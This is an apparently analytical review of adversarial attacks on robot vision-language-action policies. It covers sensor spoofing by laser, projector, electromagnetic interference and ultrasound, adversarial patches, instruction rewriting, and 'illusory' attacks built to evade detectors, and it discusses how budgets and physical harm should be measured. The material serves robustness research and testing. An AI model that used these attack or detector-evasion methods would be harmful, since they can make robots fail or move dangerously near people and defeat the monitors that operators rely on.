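*Phantom Menace* (Lu, Chen and colleagues) studies eight attacks that use light, sound and electromagnetic signals to interfere with a robot's cameras and microphones. Six target the cameras. A laser can blind the sensor or add coloured strips to the picture, and a projector can add a false image. Electromagnetic interference can discolour strips of the image or misplace part of the frame. Ultrasound can disturb a camera's motion sensor, so that its stabilization software blurs a steady picture. The other two attacks drown out spoken instructions or add false ones. The paper assumes the attacker has only black-box access and cannot edit the digital images.

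The researchers built simulated versions of the attacks, some from recordings of real interference and some from earlier publications, and ran each camera attack at three strengths. They define the strengths by their effect on the image:

| Attack | Setting | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser blinding | Weight of the pattern | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Light projection | Weight of the pattern | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
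| Laser colour strips | Weight of the pattern | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Electromagnetic colour strips | Number of strips | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| Electromagnetic truncation | Share of the image | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Ultrasound blur | Standard deviation | 5 | 10 | 20 |

None of these settings is in watts or decibels. A pattern weight of 0.5 might come from a dim projector near the lens or a bright one across the room. Doubling a projector's distance cuts the light that reaches the lens to about a quarter, and automatic exposure may offset part of the change. A building manager therefore can't use the weights to work out how far away to keep visitors.

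The three labels also aren't comparable across attacks. On LIBERO-Spatial, one of the four LIBERO task suites, OpenVLA normally completed 84.7% of tasks. It completed 59.4% under "strong" light projection but 3.4% under "weak" ultrasound blur. Within one attack, a higher setting did not always do more harm. With 8, 12 and 16 discoloured strips, OpenVLA completed 63.6%, 34.8% and 45.0% of the same tasks, respectively, possibly because the position of the strips matters more than their number.

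Lu and colleagues then used real devices to attack a robot arm that had two cameras and a microphone. They chose the attack settings in simulation and ran ten trials for each combination of policy and attack. π0 completed all ten trials without an attack, one under light projection and none under electromagnetic truncation. In simulation, it had completed 77–98% of tasks under strong light projection and 45–95% under strong truncation, depending on the suite. The researchers describe the physical and simulated conclusions as strongly aligned. The physical trials confirm that the attacks work, but they harmed π0 far more than the simulated attacks did. The task and training data had also changed, so the attack settings are not the only possible cause of the difference. Measuring the light at the lens would have helped to separate these explanations.

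The paper's defence has the same problem. The researchers retrained the policies with attacked images making up 30% of the data, and OpenVLA's success rate under medium blur on LIBERO-Object rose from zero to 66.6%. That is a large improvement, but an owner can't infer from it how close an ultrasound source would have to be to cause trouble.

### Edits to an instruction

For text, the usual counterpart of a norm is edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sentence into another. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SABER*, used it to limit a small language model that they trained to rewrite robot instructions. The model could alter characters, swap words or add clauses, using a set of editing tools. Its budget had the form

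$$B(z) \le B_{\max}$$

where *z* is the sequence of edits and *B* is their total cost. In the experiments, the attacker could make at most 200 character edits and call the tools four times per episode. It learned from trials against π0.5, and the researchers then tested it on new tasks with six policies, including π0.5.

When the attacker's goal was to make the robot fail, it used 13.0 character edits on average, or 6.5% of the cap (the paper's text gives 10.6%, which does not match its results table). Average task success across the six policies fell from 93.9% to 73.3%, and on LIBERO-Goal it fell from 100% to 51.1%. Each policy had only 15 attacked episodes per suite, so one episode changes its score by almost seven percentage points. All tests were in simulation.

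Whether 200 edits is a small budget depends on the length of the sentence. "Put the bowl on the plate" has 25 characters, so an attacker with 200 edits could replace it completely. Even 13 edits amount to about half its length. A cap relative to the sentence length would be easier to interpret. The average number of edits used is more informative here than the cap.

Edit distance also ignores meaning. Changing "plate" to "stove" takes four edits and gives the robot a different task, while adding "could you please" and a space takes 17 and leaves the task the same. A robot told to put the bowl on the stove follows its instruction by doing so, but Wu and colleagues would count this as a failure because the robot hasn't done the original task.

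This may partly explain the result on LIBERO-Goal, where the scene stays the same and only the instruction identifies the task. Wu and colleagues attribute the suite's vulnerability to its demands on planning, but the sensor experiments suggest that reliance on the instruction also contributes. When Lu and colleagues removed the instruction, π0 still completed 27.6% of LIBERO-Spatial tasks, because the scene often reveals the task, but only 4.6% of LIBERO-Goal tasks.

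*When Alignment Fails* (Yan, Xie et al., 2025) sorts wording changes by how they affect meaning. Some make the object vague, for example by replacing its name with "it". Others change a colour or size, loosen a location ("left-most" becomes "on the left"), or introduce a negation. A version of OpenVLA trained for LIBERO failed on average 74% of the time when references were vague, and 40% when locations and quantities were loosened. But if "it" replaces the only mention of an object, a person might not know what to pick up either. A robustness test needs edits that leave the correct action unchanged. Testers can check this by asking people to carry out both versions of the instruction.

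### Size over time

A robot may process hundreds of images while doing one task, and a per-frame limit leaves open how many of them the attacker may alter. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, set a single L2 budget *B* for the whole episode:

$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_t \|\delta_t\|_2^2} \le B$$

The attacker may divide this budget among the time steps *t* in any way. Suppose an episode has 300 frames and the tester sets *B* to about 211, which is just enough for a full-frame change of 8/255 in every frame. The attacker could instead show the 32-pixel patch from the earlier comparison in 57 frames and leave the rest unchanged.

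An attacker can gain by concentrating the perturbation on the moments when errors matter most. Kumar and colleagues give the example of the video game Pong, where an error matters much more when the ball is about to reach the paddle than when it is moving away. For a robot arm, the equivalent moment might be when the gripper closes. Averaging the perturbation size over the episode would hide an attack concentrated on that moment.

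The two kinds of limit also lead to different guarantees. A per-step guarantee is usually that the action at each step will not change. If it fails at one step, it may provide no useful information about the result of the episode. Kumar and colleagues instead proved a lower bound on the expected total reward for a policy that adds random noise to its observations, so some actions may change as long as the total stays high enough. They tested the method on two video games and two simple control problems. In Pong and in a pole-balancing task, the guaranteed score against any attack within the limit was higher than the score of undefended policies under a practical attack.

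A report should state what percentage of the images the policy used were attacked, because the policy may use far fewer images than the camera records. π0 usually takes in a new image every half-second. If its camera records 30 frames a second, an attacker who knows the timing could alter every image the policy uses by changing one frame in fifteen, or about 7% of the recorded frames.

Perturbations also differ in whether they stay the same from frame to frame. A printed patch has to work unchanged in every frame, whereas the attack by Zhang and colleagues computes a new perturbation for each one, which gives the attacker far more freedom within the same ε. Each search step took about 0.06 seconds on a data-centre graphics card, so six steps took about 0.36 seconds, or roughly two of OpenVLA's normal control cycles. A simulator can pause for the calculation, but a moving robot can't, and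 a delay of that length might reveal the attack. Wang and colleagues' patch needed about 15 hours of computing in advance, according to Zhang and colleagues, but almost none during the task. The budget of any attack that recomputes its pattern should therefore include the time available per frame.

Many physical disturbances fall between these extremes, because they change gradually. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, give the example of wind, which seldom blows hard from the north-west at one moment and from the south-east at the next. They added a second limit to the usual one:

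$$\|\delta_t\| \le \varepsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad \|\delta_{t+1} - \delta_t\| \le \bar\varepsilon$$

With ε̄ = 0, the perturbation never changes. Once ε̄ reaches 2ε, the second limit has no effect, because two perturbations of size at most ε can't differ by more than 2ε. In most experiments, Liang and colleagues set ε̄ to a fifth of ε.

Liang and colleagues tested simulated walking and running bodies, whose policies read numerical states instead of images. Against one hardened policy, the attack did more damage with a tight second limit than with a loose one. Every attack that obeys the tight limit also obeys the loose one, so the test with the loose limit had underestimated the policy's vulnerability. The better explanation, which they also offer, is that the tighter limit gave the attacker fewer options to search and made a good attack easier to find.

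In a newer proposal, *TCRL* (2026), the second limit adapts to the attack. At each step it grows by a fraction α of the size of the previous perturbation:

$$\bar\varepsilon_t = \bar\varepsilon_{t-1} + \alpha\,\|\delta_{t-1}\|$$

As written, this limit can grow but never shrink. If every perturbation has size ε and α is 0.1, the limit rises by 2ε within 20 steps and then no longer restricts the attack. A tester who uses such a rule should report when this happens.

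For robots, the tester also has to decide whether to measure the change between steps in the camera image or in the physical scene. A sticker on a table does not change, but it moves across the wrist camera's image as the arm moves. A limit on pixel changes from frame to frame could rule out this ordinary attack, which a limit on changes to the sticker itself would allow.

### Detectability as a budget

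The measures so far describe how much an attacker changes. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, proposed limiting how easily the robot could tell that something had changed. Their attacker alters what a policy observes and tries to minimize its return, the total reward it collects. The limit applies to the trajectory, the full sequence of observations and actions in an episode:

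$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho \,\|\, \rho_{\text{attack}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\rho}\!\left[\log\frac{\rho(\tau)}{\rho_{\text{attack}}(\tau)}\right] \le \varepsilon$$

Here ρ(τ) is the probability that the policy experiences trajectory τ without an attack, and ρ_attack(τ) is the probability under attack. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the two distributions differ. This ε is in units of KL divergence, not in brightness levels. If ε is zero, the two distributions are identical, and no detector that uses only these trajectories can do better than guessing.

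A one-step example shows how this limits the attacker. The world starts in state A with probability 1/3 or in state B with probability 2/3. The policy observes the state and chooses one of two actions. Without an attack, it always chooses correctly and its average return is 1. An attacker who always shows the wrong state reduces the return to 0. But the policy then observes A two-thirds of the time instead of one-third, and it could detect this change over many rounds.

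To stay undetectable, the attacker must show A in 1/3 of all rounds. They can do this by always showing B when the true state is A, and showing A half the time when the true state is B. The policy then sees A with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. It chooses the right action only when the true state is B and the attacker shows B, which happens in the remaining third of rounds. Its return is 1/6, which is consistent with a reward of 0.5 for the correct action in B, 2 for the correct action in A and 0 for mistakes. Requiring the attack to be completely undetectable therefore raises the policy's return from 0 to 1/6.

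A perturbation can be undetectable in this sense and still be very large. In a pole-balancing task, the researchers gave the policy a mirror image of the true starting position and then simulated how that false scene would respond to each action. The policy's observations were consistent and obeyed the usual physics, while the real pole fell over. The policy's average score dropped from 500 to 30, but the detector raised the alarm about as often as it did without an attack. A replayed recording would be easier to detect because the recorded arm would not respond to the robot's commands.

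The main tests covered four simulated control tasks, with a detector set to raise a false alarm in 3% of normal episodes. The attacks also had a per-step L2 limit of 0.2 on rescaled observations. The detector caught a conventional attack in 96–100% of episodes, depending on the task, but caught the attacks trained to avoid detection in at most 4%. The attacks trained to avoid detection did less damage than the conventional one. In the running task, the average score was 2,595 without an attack, −241 under the attack trained to avoid detection and −1,644 under the conventional attack.

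Franzmeyer and colleagues also showed short clips of two tasks to ten graduate students and asked whether each system was the same as in an introductory video. The students judged the system to be different in 81% of clips with the conventional attack, 32% of those with the hidden attack, and 34% of those with no attack. The study had too few participants and too high a false-alarm rate to rule out that a trained operator would notice the hidden attack.

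A limit on detectability also needs an observation time, because divergence adds up over independent episodes, so 100 episodes at 0.01 each give a total of 1. The paper includes a standard inequality that gives the minimum observation time. To catch half of all attacks with a 3% false-alarm rate, a detector needs a total divergence of at least 0.56, which takes at least 56 episodes at 0.01 each. A robot that does the same job all day might complete that many in a morning, though the inequality does not guarantee that any detector will succeed that soon.

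Applying this budget to a VLA would be difficult, because the divergence was already too hard to compute exactly for the tested policies, which received at most 17 numbers per step, compared with 150,528 for one OpenVLA image. During training, the researchers penalized the squared difference between each false observation and what the task's physics would predict. They also adjusted the limit to the sensitivity of their detector, so the low detection rates may not hold for a better one. The guarantee at ε = 0 covers only what the attacked policy observes. A force sensor that the attacker can't reach, or a person watching the arm, may still reveal the attack.

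## Setting the size of the budget

After choosing a measure such as L∞, a tester still has to choose the size of the budget. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (Trinh, Akhtar and Azam, 2026) compares three policies at 8/255 and calls it the canonical budget. Using a common budget makes papers easier to compare, but it doesn't explain why a robot should withstand a change of 8 brightness levels rather than 3 or 30. To justify the choice, the tester needs an argument about the camera, the people or software watching the robot, the attacker's means, or the place where the robot works.

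### Camera noise and compression

A policy should tolerate the errors its camera introduces. The smallest of these is rounding, which changes a colour value by at most half a brightness level. An attack with a budget of 1/255 can change each value by at most one level, which is only twice the maximum rounding error.

Camera noise is usually larger and depends on the light. Light reaches a pixel as a random number of photons, which the sensor turns into electrons. If a pixel collects *N* electrons on average, the count varies by about √*N* from frame to frame. Suppose 10,000 electrons correspond to full brightness. A mid-grey pixel then collects 5,000, give or take 71, or 1.8 brightness levels. In dim light, the camera may amplify the signal so that 1,000 electrons count as full brightness, and the variation at mid-grey rises to 5.7 levels.

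| Change to the image | Typical size (RMS) in brightness levels |
|---|---|
| Rounding to 8 bits | 0.3 |
| Full-frame attack at 1/255 | Up to 1 |
| Photon noise in good light (calculated) | 1.8 |
| Photon noise in dim light (calculated) | 5.7 |
| Full-frame attack at 8/255 | Up to 8 |
| Full-frame attack at 16/255 | Up to 16 |
| Strongest random noise in Trinh and colleagues' tests | 51 |

The calculated figures leave out electronic noise and the camera's own processing, so they cannot replace a measurement. Trinh and colleagues say they did not calibrate their noise levels to any camera. To get a figure for a particular robot, a tester can film a motionless scene under steady light for a few hundred frames and compute how much each colour value varies from frame to frame. The tester should measure the images as the policy receives them, after any resizing. Compression can make the same error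 in every frame, so the tester has to measure that error separately by comparing compressed images with uncompressed ones.

The table uses RMS because L∞ exaggerates random noise. With noise of 1.8 levels and 150,528 colour values per frame, an average of at least one value per frame will be off by 8 levels or more. Noise alone can therefore produce as large an L∞ change as an attacker who shifts every value by 8 levels.

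The weakness of this justification is that camera noise, unlike an attack, is random. Trinh and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous actions. Its success rate was 96.5% on clean images and 89.0% under their strongest random noise, but 18.2% under an attack at 8/255, which is less than a sixth the size of that noise. Camera noise can therefore justify the size of a test perturbation, but a camera would almost never produce the pattern used in the attack.

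Compression can also remove part of an attack. Tai (2026), in *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free*, saved attacked images as JPEGs of quality 50, which removed 71% of the variance that an 8/255 attack caused in OpenVLA's image features. A budget should therefore state whether the attacker alters the image before or after compression.

### What an observer or a detector would notice

Papers often defend a small ε by saying that nobody would see the change, but they disagree about how large a change people can see. Tai describes a perturbation of 16/255 as imperceptible to humans, while Zhang and colleagues call their full-frame perturbations of 4/255 perceptible, apparently judging from pictures in which they had amplified the changes for display. Neither paper reports a test with observers. An owner who wants to rely on this argument could show the robot's operators clean and altered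 video and find the smallest ε at which they can tell the two apart better than by guessing. The result might not hold for other operators, screens or scenes.

Software detectors don't necessarily provide a limit either. Trinh and colleagues tested one on DeepThinkVLA, a policy that writes a short plan before it acts. The detector checks whether the plan fits the instruction. They scored it by the chance that it rates a random attacked episode as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Against a simple one-step attack, the score was 0.67 at ε = 2/255, 0.55 at 8/255 and 0.64 at 32/255, so this detector gives no reason to stop at any particular ε in that range.

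A second detector also looked for unusual actions. On LIBERO-Object, it scored 0.90 against an ordinary attack at ε = 8/255. When the attack's search also avoided unusual actions, the score fell to 0.67 at the same ε. Whether an attack is detected therefore depends partly on whether the attacker knows about the detector, and a limit on brightness levels can't account for that.

### What the attacker can place or afford

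In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked two policies, π0 and RDT, with a patterned ball of 3 cm radius. In simulation, they placed it at random points in the workspace, visible to at least two of the robot's three cameras. They searched for the pattern by trial and error, observing only the policies' behaviour. The search took about a week on one data-centre graphics card. Across 13 two-armed tasks, the ball reduced average success by 31.2% to 39.9%, depending on the policy.

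A building manager can act on such a budget, for example by keeping loose objects away from the work surface. But the researchers chose the 3 cm figure themselves, and a visitor who can bring one small ball can probably bring a larger one, or two. The computing limit will also become outdated as hardware gets cheaper. A tester who justifies a budget this way should try several sizes and give the reason for the largest.

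For an attacker who controls the digital feed, this argument justifies a limit on computing time but not on ε. In Trinh and colleagues' tests, computing a ten-step attack made an episode take about ten times as long, which limits how thoroughly the attacker can search.

### What varies at the site

A tester can also record the robot's workplace for some weeks and require the policy to handle the range of conditions that occurred. This suits a reliability claim well, but the range is hard to convert into an ε. If the evening sun brightens a table by 30 levels, an ε of 30/255 would allow far more than sunlight does, because sunlight brightens neighbouring pixels together, while an attacker with that budget could draw false edges across the table.

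Physical units avoid this problem, and some variation, such as a change in the arm's starting position, can't be measured in brightness levels. That change lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate by 57.5 percentage points in Trinh and colleagues' tests on LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark of natural variation.

The record covers only the conditions present during recording. For example, data collected over a few weeks in June will not include low winter sun. An attacker also has no reason to stay within the usual range.

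### The task has to stay achievable

A budget can also be too large to be fair, for example if it lets an attacker black out the only camera. The tester should count only perturbations that leave the task achievable, meaning that the robot is still physically able to do it and its inputs still contain enough information.

One condition can hold without the other. If somebody puts the cup on a high shelf, the camera may show it clearly, but the arm can't reach it. If somebody edits the camera feed so that the cup appears 10 cm to the left, the arm can reach the real cup, but a policy that relies on that feed can't locate it. An unaltered second camera would make the task achievable again.

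A perturbation can change the action a task requires while leaving the task achievable. If it moves the real cup 10 cm to the left, a policy that repeats its original movement will miss. Robustness therefore has to mean completing the task. A policy that ignored its camera and always played back one recorded movement would get a perfect score on any test that only compares actions before and after a perturbation.

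Comparing actions makes more sense when the perturbation changes the image but not the scene. Tai's measure of robustness, which is based on how much information the attacked action gives about the clean one, assumes that the correct action stays fixed. In a closed loop, this assumption holds only until the attack changes where the arm is, because a different action may then be correct.

A definition based on the task avoids the problem:

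$$R(\varepsilon) = \operatorname*{average}_{s}\ \min_{\delta \in A(s,\varepsilon)} P(\text{task completed} \mid s, \delta)$$

Here *s* is a starting scene, and *A*(*s*, ε) is the set of perturbations within the budget that leave the task achievable in that scene. The formula takes the perturbation that makes success least likely in each scene, then averages the results over scenes.

To check whether the task is still achievable, the tester can have a person steer the robot using only the altered video, then compare that person's success with their success on clean video. If the tester moves objects, a motion planner that knows their true positions can check whether the arm can still reach them.

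Objects added to the scene need a further check, because they may hide the cup or block the arm. Wang and colleagues kept their patches off the objects and the robot, yet even a patch of random noise raised OpenVLA's failure rate on LIBERO-Spatial from 15.3% to 28.8%. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) includes random and blank patches as comparisons. For an object like Yang and colleagues' ball, the equivalent comparison is a plain ball in the same place.

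### Testing at several budgets

Any justification for a budget can be disputed, so a tester should measure success at several budgets. Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this for π0.5 on three LIBERO-Spatial tasks in *Breaking Flow-Matching Embodied Policies with Trajectory-Coupled Adversarial Perturbations*. They compared two white-box attacks, each of which runs 40 search steps whenever the policy takes in a new image, every five actions. The endpoint attack is optimized only to change the final actions. The flow attack is also optimized to make the flow-matching process deviate at each of its five steps.

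The table gives the drop in success rate, where 1.00 would mean a fall from 100% to zero.

| ε | Attack | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | Flow | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 1/255 | Endpoint | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2/255 | Flow | 0.91 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| 2/255 | Endpoint | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| 3/255 | Flow | 0.98 | Not tested | Not tested |
| 3/255 | Endpoint | 0.98 | Not tested | Not tested |

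The attacks look equally strong at 3/255, but at 1/255 the flow attack does more than twice as much damage on task 1. Results differ even more between tasks than between attacks. At 2/255, the flow attack nearly always makes π0.5 fail on task 1 but reduces its success on task 2 by only about a third. A modest defence tested on task 1 at 3/255 might look useless, even if it helped a good deal at 1/255.

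The gap at 1/255 is based on few trials. Pan and colleagues report eight random seeds with three trials each, but their results for single seeds are multiples of one fifth, which suggests five per seed. In that case, the flow attack caused 15 failures in 40 episodes and the endpoint attack caused 7. The flow attack did at least as well on every seed, so the difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

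Pan and colleagues also limited the perturbation's RMS to 0.02, but this had no effect. The RMS of a perturbation cannot exceed its largest single change, which was already limited to 3/255, or about 0.0118. The RMS limit would matter only if the limit on single changes were above about 5.1/255. A tester who sets two limits should check that each one excludes some perturbations that the other allows.

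### The budget that halves success

A full curve is the best record, but one number taken from it makes a convenient summary. A natural choice is the budget at which the policy loses half of its clean successes:

$$S(\varepsilon_{50}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, S(0)$$

*S*(ε) is the success rate under attack at budget ε, and *S*(0) is the success rate without an attack. A fixed threshold of 50% failures would work badly for policies that often fail even without an attack. OpenVLA, for example, fails 46.3% of trials on LIBERO-Long without an attack and 49.2% under random noise at 4/255.

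On Pan and colleagues' task 1, π0.5 almost always succeeded without an attack. The flow attack lowered its success rate by 38 percentage points at 1/255 and by 91 at 2/255, so ε₅₀ lies between those budgets. Linear interpolation gives an ε₅₀ of 1.2/255 for the flow attack and 1.5/255 for the endpoint attack. The range is safer to report than the estimate, because the success rate may not fall linearly between the two budgets and an ordinary 8-bit image can't store a change of 1.2 levels.

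The same calculation works for other published results. RD-VLA, in the last row, is a policy that refines an internal plan in repeated passes before acting.

| Policy and tasks | Source | Clean success | Success under attack | ε₅₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, one task | Pan and colleagues, flow attack | About 100% | About 62% at 1/255, 9% at 2/255 | Between 1/255 and 2/255 |
| OpenVLA, four suites | Zhang and colleagues, full-frame attack | 76.5% | 60.9% at 2/255, 9.3% at 4/255 | Between 2/255 and 4/255 |
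| DeepThinkVLA, four suites | Trinh and colleagues, PGD | 93.0% | 75.5% at 4/255, 49.8% at 8/255 | Near or above 8/255 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, four suites | Trinh and colleagues, PGD | 96.5% | 35.2% at 4/255, 18.2% at 8/255 | Below 4/255 |
| RD-VLA, four suites | Trinh and colleagues, PGD | 89.2% | 0% at both | Below 4/255 |

Rows from different papers can't be ranked against each other, because the tasks and attacks differ. Even within Trinh and colleagues' tests, the smallest budget was too large to locate ε₅₀ for two of the three policies. RD-VLA's actions changed almost as much at 4/255 as at 8/255, so it had probably collapsed well below 4/255. For DeepThinkVLA, the uncertainty at 8/255 is about ±11 percentage points, so its ε₅₀ could be slightly below that budget.

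A stronger attack can only lower ε₅₀, so a measured value is an upper bound on the true one. Weak attacks can also rank policies in the wrong order. Under a one-step attack at 8/255, OpenVLA-OFT completed 83.5% of tasks and DeepThinkVLA completed 55.8%. Under ten-step PGD at the same budget, OpenVLA-OFT completed 18.2% and DeepThinkVLA completed 49.8%.

The amount of searching should not change along the curve either. Zhang and colleagues used two search steps at 2/255, four at 4/255 and eight at 8/255. At 4/255, a fifth step raised the failure rate from 90.7% to 99.8%. Part of the drop between 2/255 and 4/255 may therefore come from the extra searching. A tester can avoid this by using enough steps at every budget that more would not change the result.

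### Tracing the 16/255 figure

Tai's abstract states that an attack at 16/255 reduces OpenVLA's success on LIBERO from 95% to under 5%. In the body of the paper, Tai credits this figure to Wang and colleagues and calls it standard. However, Wang and colleagues tested patches, and neither their main text nor their supplement contains a full-frame attack at 16/255. Without an attack, their OpenVLA models completed 76.5% of tasks on average and 88.4% in the best suite, so the 95% doesn't come from there either. An earlier version of their paper may have contained the figure, or somebody may have confused it with the patch results, some of which reached 100% failure.

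Other measurements of the clean rate are also well below 95%. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* gives OpenVLA a clean average of 68.75%, with 79.4% on LIBERO-Spatial. Zhang and colleagues' clean rates are identical to Wang and colleagues', so they are probably not a separate measurement. A rate of 95% would be more typical of OpenVLA-OFT.

Tai also ran OpenVLA on LIBERO-Spatial, with six episodes at each budget. The model succeeded in all six without an attack, five at 2/255, four at 4/255, two at 8/255 and none at 16/255. The six failures at 16/255 are compatible with a true success rate of up to 39% at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 5% at the same confidence would take 59 failures in a row.

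Zhang and colleagues provide much stronger evidence. At 8/255, OpenVLA failed in all 2,000 of their attacked trials. The perturbation may have exceeded 8/255, because the paper's equations limit each search step but not the accumulated change. If the program does the same, up to 8 levels of starting noise plus eight steps of one level each could bring the total to at most 16/255.

A full-frame attack within 16/255 can reduce OpenVLA's success on LIBERO from about 76.5% to zero in simulation, if the attacker has the weights of its vision encoder and can compute a new perturbation for every image. The evidence does not support the starting point of 95% or the credit to Wang and colleagues. 16/255 is also a poor budget for comparing attacks on OpenVLA, because success may already fall to zero at 8/255.

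## Measuring the effect on physical action

OpenVLA failed in all 2,000 trials when Zhang and colleagues attacked it at 8/255. This failure rate doesn't show whether the arm froze, missed the object or swept everything off the table. A change in a policy's output is not in itself harm, and a failed task is often harmless. Testers have to trace an attack's effect from the output to the arm, the task and the surroundings to learn what it does physically.

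| Outcome | What to record | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in the action | Difference from a reference action | Millimetres and degrees per command |
| Deviation of the path | Distance of the hand from its usual path | Centimetres |
| Task failure | Whether the robot finishes in time | Share of trials |
| Limit violation | Whether the machine exceeds a speed, force or workspace limit | Metres per second, newtons, centimetres |
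| Contact or damage | What the robot hits, how hard, and what breaks | Newtons, damaged objects, injuries |

The outcomes become more serious down the table, but one does not always lead to the next. A robot that stops halfway has failed its task but may be safe, although stopping can be dangerous if, for example, the arm is pressing somebody's hand against a tabletop. If a robot knocks over a glass while moving a cup to the sink, the trial still counts as a success in the success rate as long as the cup ends up there.

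Xie, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *STRONG-VLA* that robustness should be judged by task completion instead of single predictions, because early errors can accumulate. But completion rates can miss large changes in safety. The survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) cites a training method that cut a VLA's cumulative cost of safety violations by 83.6% in mobile robot tasks, while its success rate rose only slightly.

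Path deviation is harder to define than it looks. Comparing the hand's position at equal times exaggerates the deviation if the attacked arm follows the usual path more slowly. One solution is to take the distance from each attacked position *p* to the nearest point *q* on the clean path, and report the largest:

$$D = \max_t\ \min_s\ \|p_t - q_s\|$$

An arm that freezes at the start scores zero on this measure, so the tester should also record how far the arm got along the path. Flow-matching policies can take a different path on each clean run, so the typical *D* between two clean runs is a useful baseline.

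### Normalized action discrepancy

Wang and colleagues proposed normalized action discrepancy (NAD) as a measure of the shift in the action. For each output number *i*, it divides the error by the largest error that the action range allows, then averages over the set *I* of outputs under study:

$$\mathrm{NAD} = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I} \frac{|\hat a_i - a_i|}{\max\left(a_i - a_i^{\min},\ a_i^{\max} - a_i\right)}$$

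Here *a* is the correct action, taken from a recorded demonstration, and *â* is the policy's output under attack. Suppose an output can range from −1 to 1, the correct value is 0.2, and the attacked policy outputs −0.4. The error is 0.6 and the largest possible error is 1.2, so the NAD is 50%.

The researchers tested several patches on OpenVLA in simulation, with 500 trials in each of the four LIBERO suites. The table shows the patches they designed with simulated data.

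| Patch designed to | Outputs targeted | NAD | Average failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | None | Not reported | 23.5% |
| Random noise | None | Not reported | 28.3% |
| Make the correct bin unlikely | x | 14.1% | 99.8% |
| Make the correct bin unlikely | x, y, z | 11.4% | 99.5% |
| Make the error as large as possible | x | 21.0% | 99.8% |
| Make the error as large as possible | x, y, z | 17.9% | 100% |
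| Turn the movement the wrong way | x, y, z | 14.5% | 89.7% |

Wang and colleagues' own attacks, in the last three rows, had NADs of 14–21% and failure rates of about 90–100%. The comparison attack that targeted all three directions had the lowest NAD, 11.4%, but still made OpenVLA fail almost every time. NAD therefore does not rank these attacks by how often the robot fails. It may better reflect how the robot fails, since the trajectory plots show larger detours for the patch that maximizes the error than for the comparison attack.

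Patches designed with recordings of real robots had a higher NAD (24–33%), but most of them caused fewer failures in the same simulated tasks, with average failure rates of 71–100%. This is probably partly because the two measures come from different data. Wang and colleagues report a single NAD per attack and appear to compute it on recorded frames, whereas they measure the failure rate in closed-loop trials. They give no NAD for the unattacked policy, whose actions also won't match the demonstrations exactly, so some of the 14–21% is ordinary error.

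NAD also ignores the direction of an error, so shifts that alternate left and right and cancel out can have the same NAD as shifts that always point left. Averaging over outputs hides other differences, because it can combine a few millimetres of movement, a few degrees of rotation and a gripper that opens at the wrong moment into one number.

### Freezing one axis

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues designed patches to hold a single output at zero, which roughly means no movement along or around that axis. Patches targeting any one of the three directions of movement made OpenVLA fail in more than 99% of trials. The robot couldn't reach the object, so it failed even without moving violently.

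Holding the rotation about the x-axis at zero caused an average failure rate of 67.6%, compared with 98.2% and 93.2% for the other two rotations. The researchers explain that the gripper can do some tasks, such as grasping a bowl, without this rotation. That explanation is incomplete, because the failure rate was 94.0% on LIBERO-Spatial, where every task is to pick up a bowl, but 37.4% on LIBERO-Object. A patch aimed at one output may also disturb the others, since the same network produces them all.

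They also tried forcing movement along the x-axis instead of preventing it. With a target of half the maximum, the average failure rate was 82.5% or 87.8%, depending on the direction. With the maximum as the target, it was 78.4% or 74.2%, and those patches also came less close to their target. Freezing the axis caused the highest failure rate, but a maximum command is more dangerous to a person standing next to the arm.

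### From NAD to millimetres

The physical size of an action depends on the controller that carries it out. LIBERO runs on robosuite, a robot simulator. By default, robosuite maps an output of 1 to a movement of 50 mm or a rotation of 0.5 radians, and accepts 20 commands a second. A LIBERO installation or a real robot may use other settings, so testers should check their own.

With the defaults, each direction covers 100 mm, from −50 to +50. If the policy's 256 bins span that range, one bin is about 0.4 mm. An NAD of 21% corresponds to 10.5 mm per command if the correct action is zero:

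$$0.21 \times 50\ \text{mm} = 10.5\ \text{mm}, \qquad 10.5\ \text{mm} \times 20\ \text{s}^{-1} = 0.21\ \text{m/s}$$

If the correct action is at one end of the range, the largest possible error is 100 mm, and the same NAD corresponds to an error of 21 mm.

The arm does not move this far, because the controller behaves like a damped spring. According to robosuite's *Composite Controllers*, it pulls the hand towards the goal with a force that grows with the remaining distance and shrinks with the hand's speed. For movement along one axis, with the robot's own weight and inertia compensated, this amounts to

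$$\ddot{x} = k_p\,(x_{\text{goal}} - x) - k_v\,\dot{x}$$

The default *k*ₚ is 150, and the default damping makes *k*ᵥ equal to 2√150, or about 24.5. Solving the equation for a hand that starts at rest gives the share of the distance it covers in time *t*:

$$1 - (1 + \omega t)\,e^{-\omega t}, \qquad \omega = \sqrt{k_p} \approx 12.2\ \text{s}^{-1}$$

When the next command arrives after 0.05 seconds, the hand has moved 1.3 mm of the commanded 10.5 mm, or about 13%. By default, the controller measures the next goal from the hand's current position, so it discards the unfinished part of the movement. If the same command repeats, the hand speeds up until it covers about 27% of the commanded distance each time.

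| Output | Commanded | Calculated steady speed |
|---|---|---|
| One bin | 0.4 mm, or 8 mm/s | 2 mm/s |
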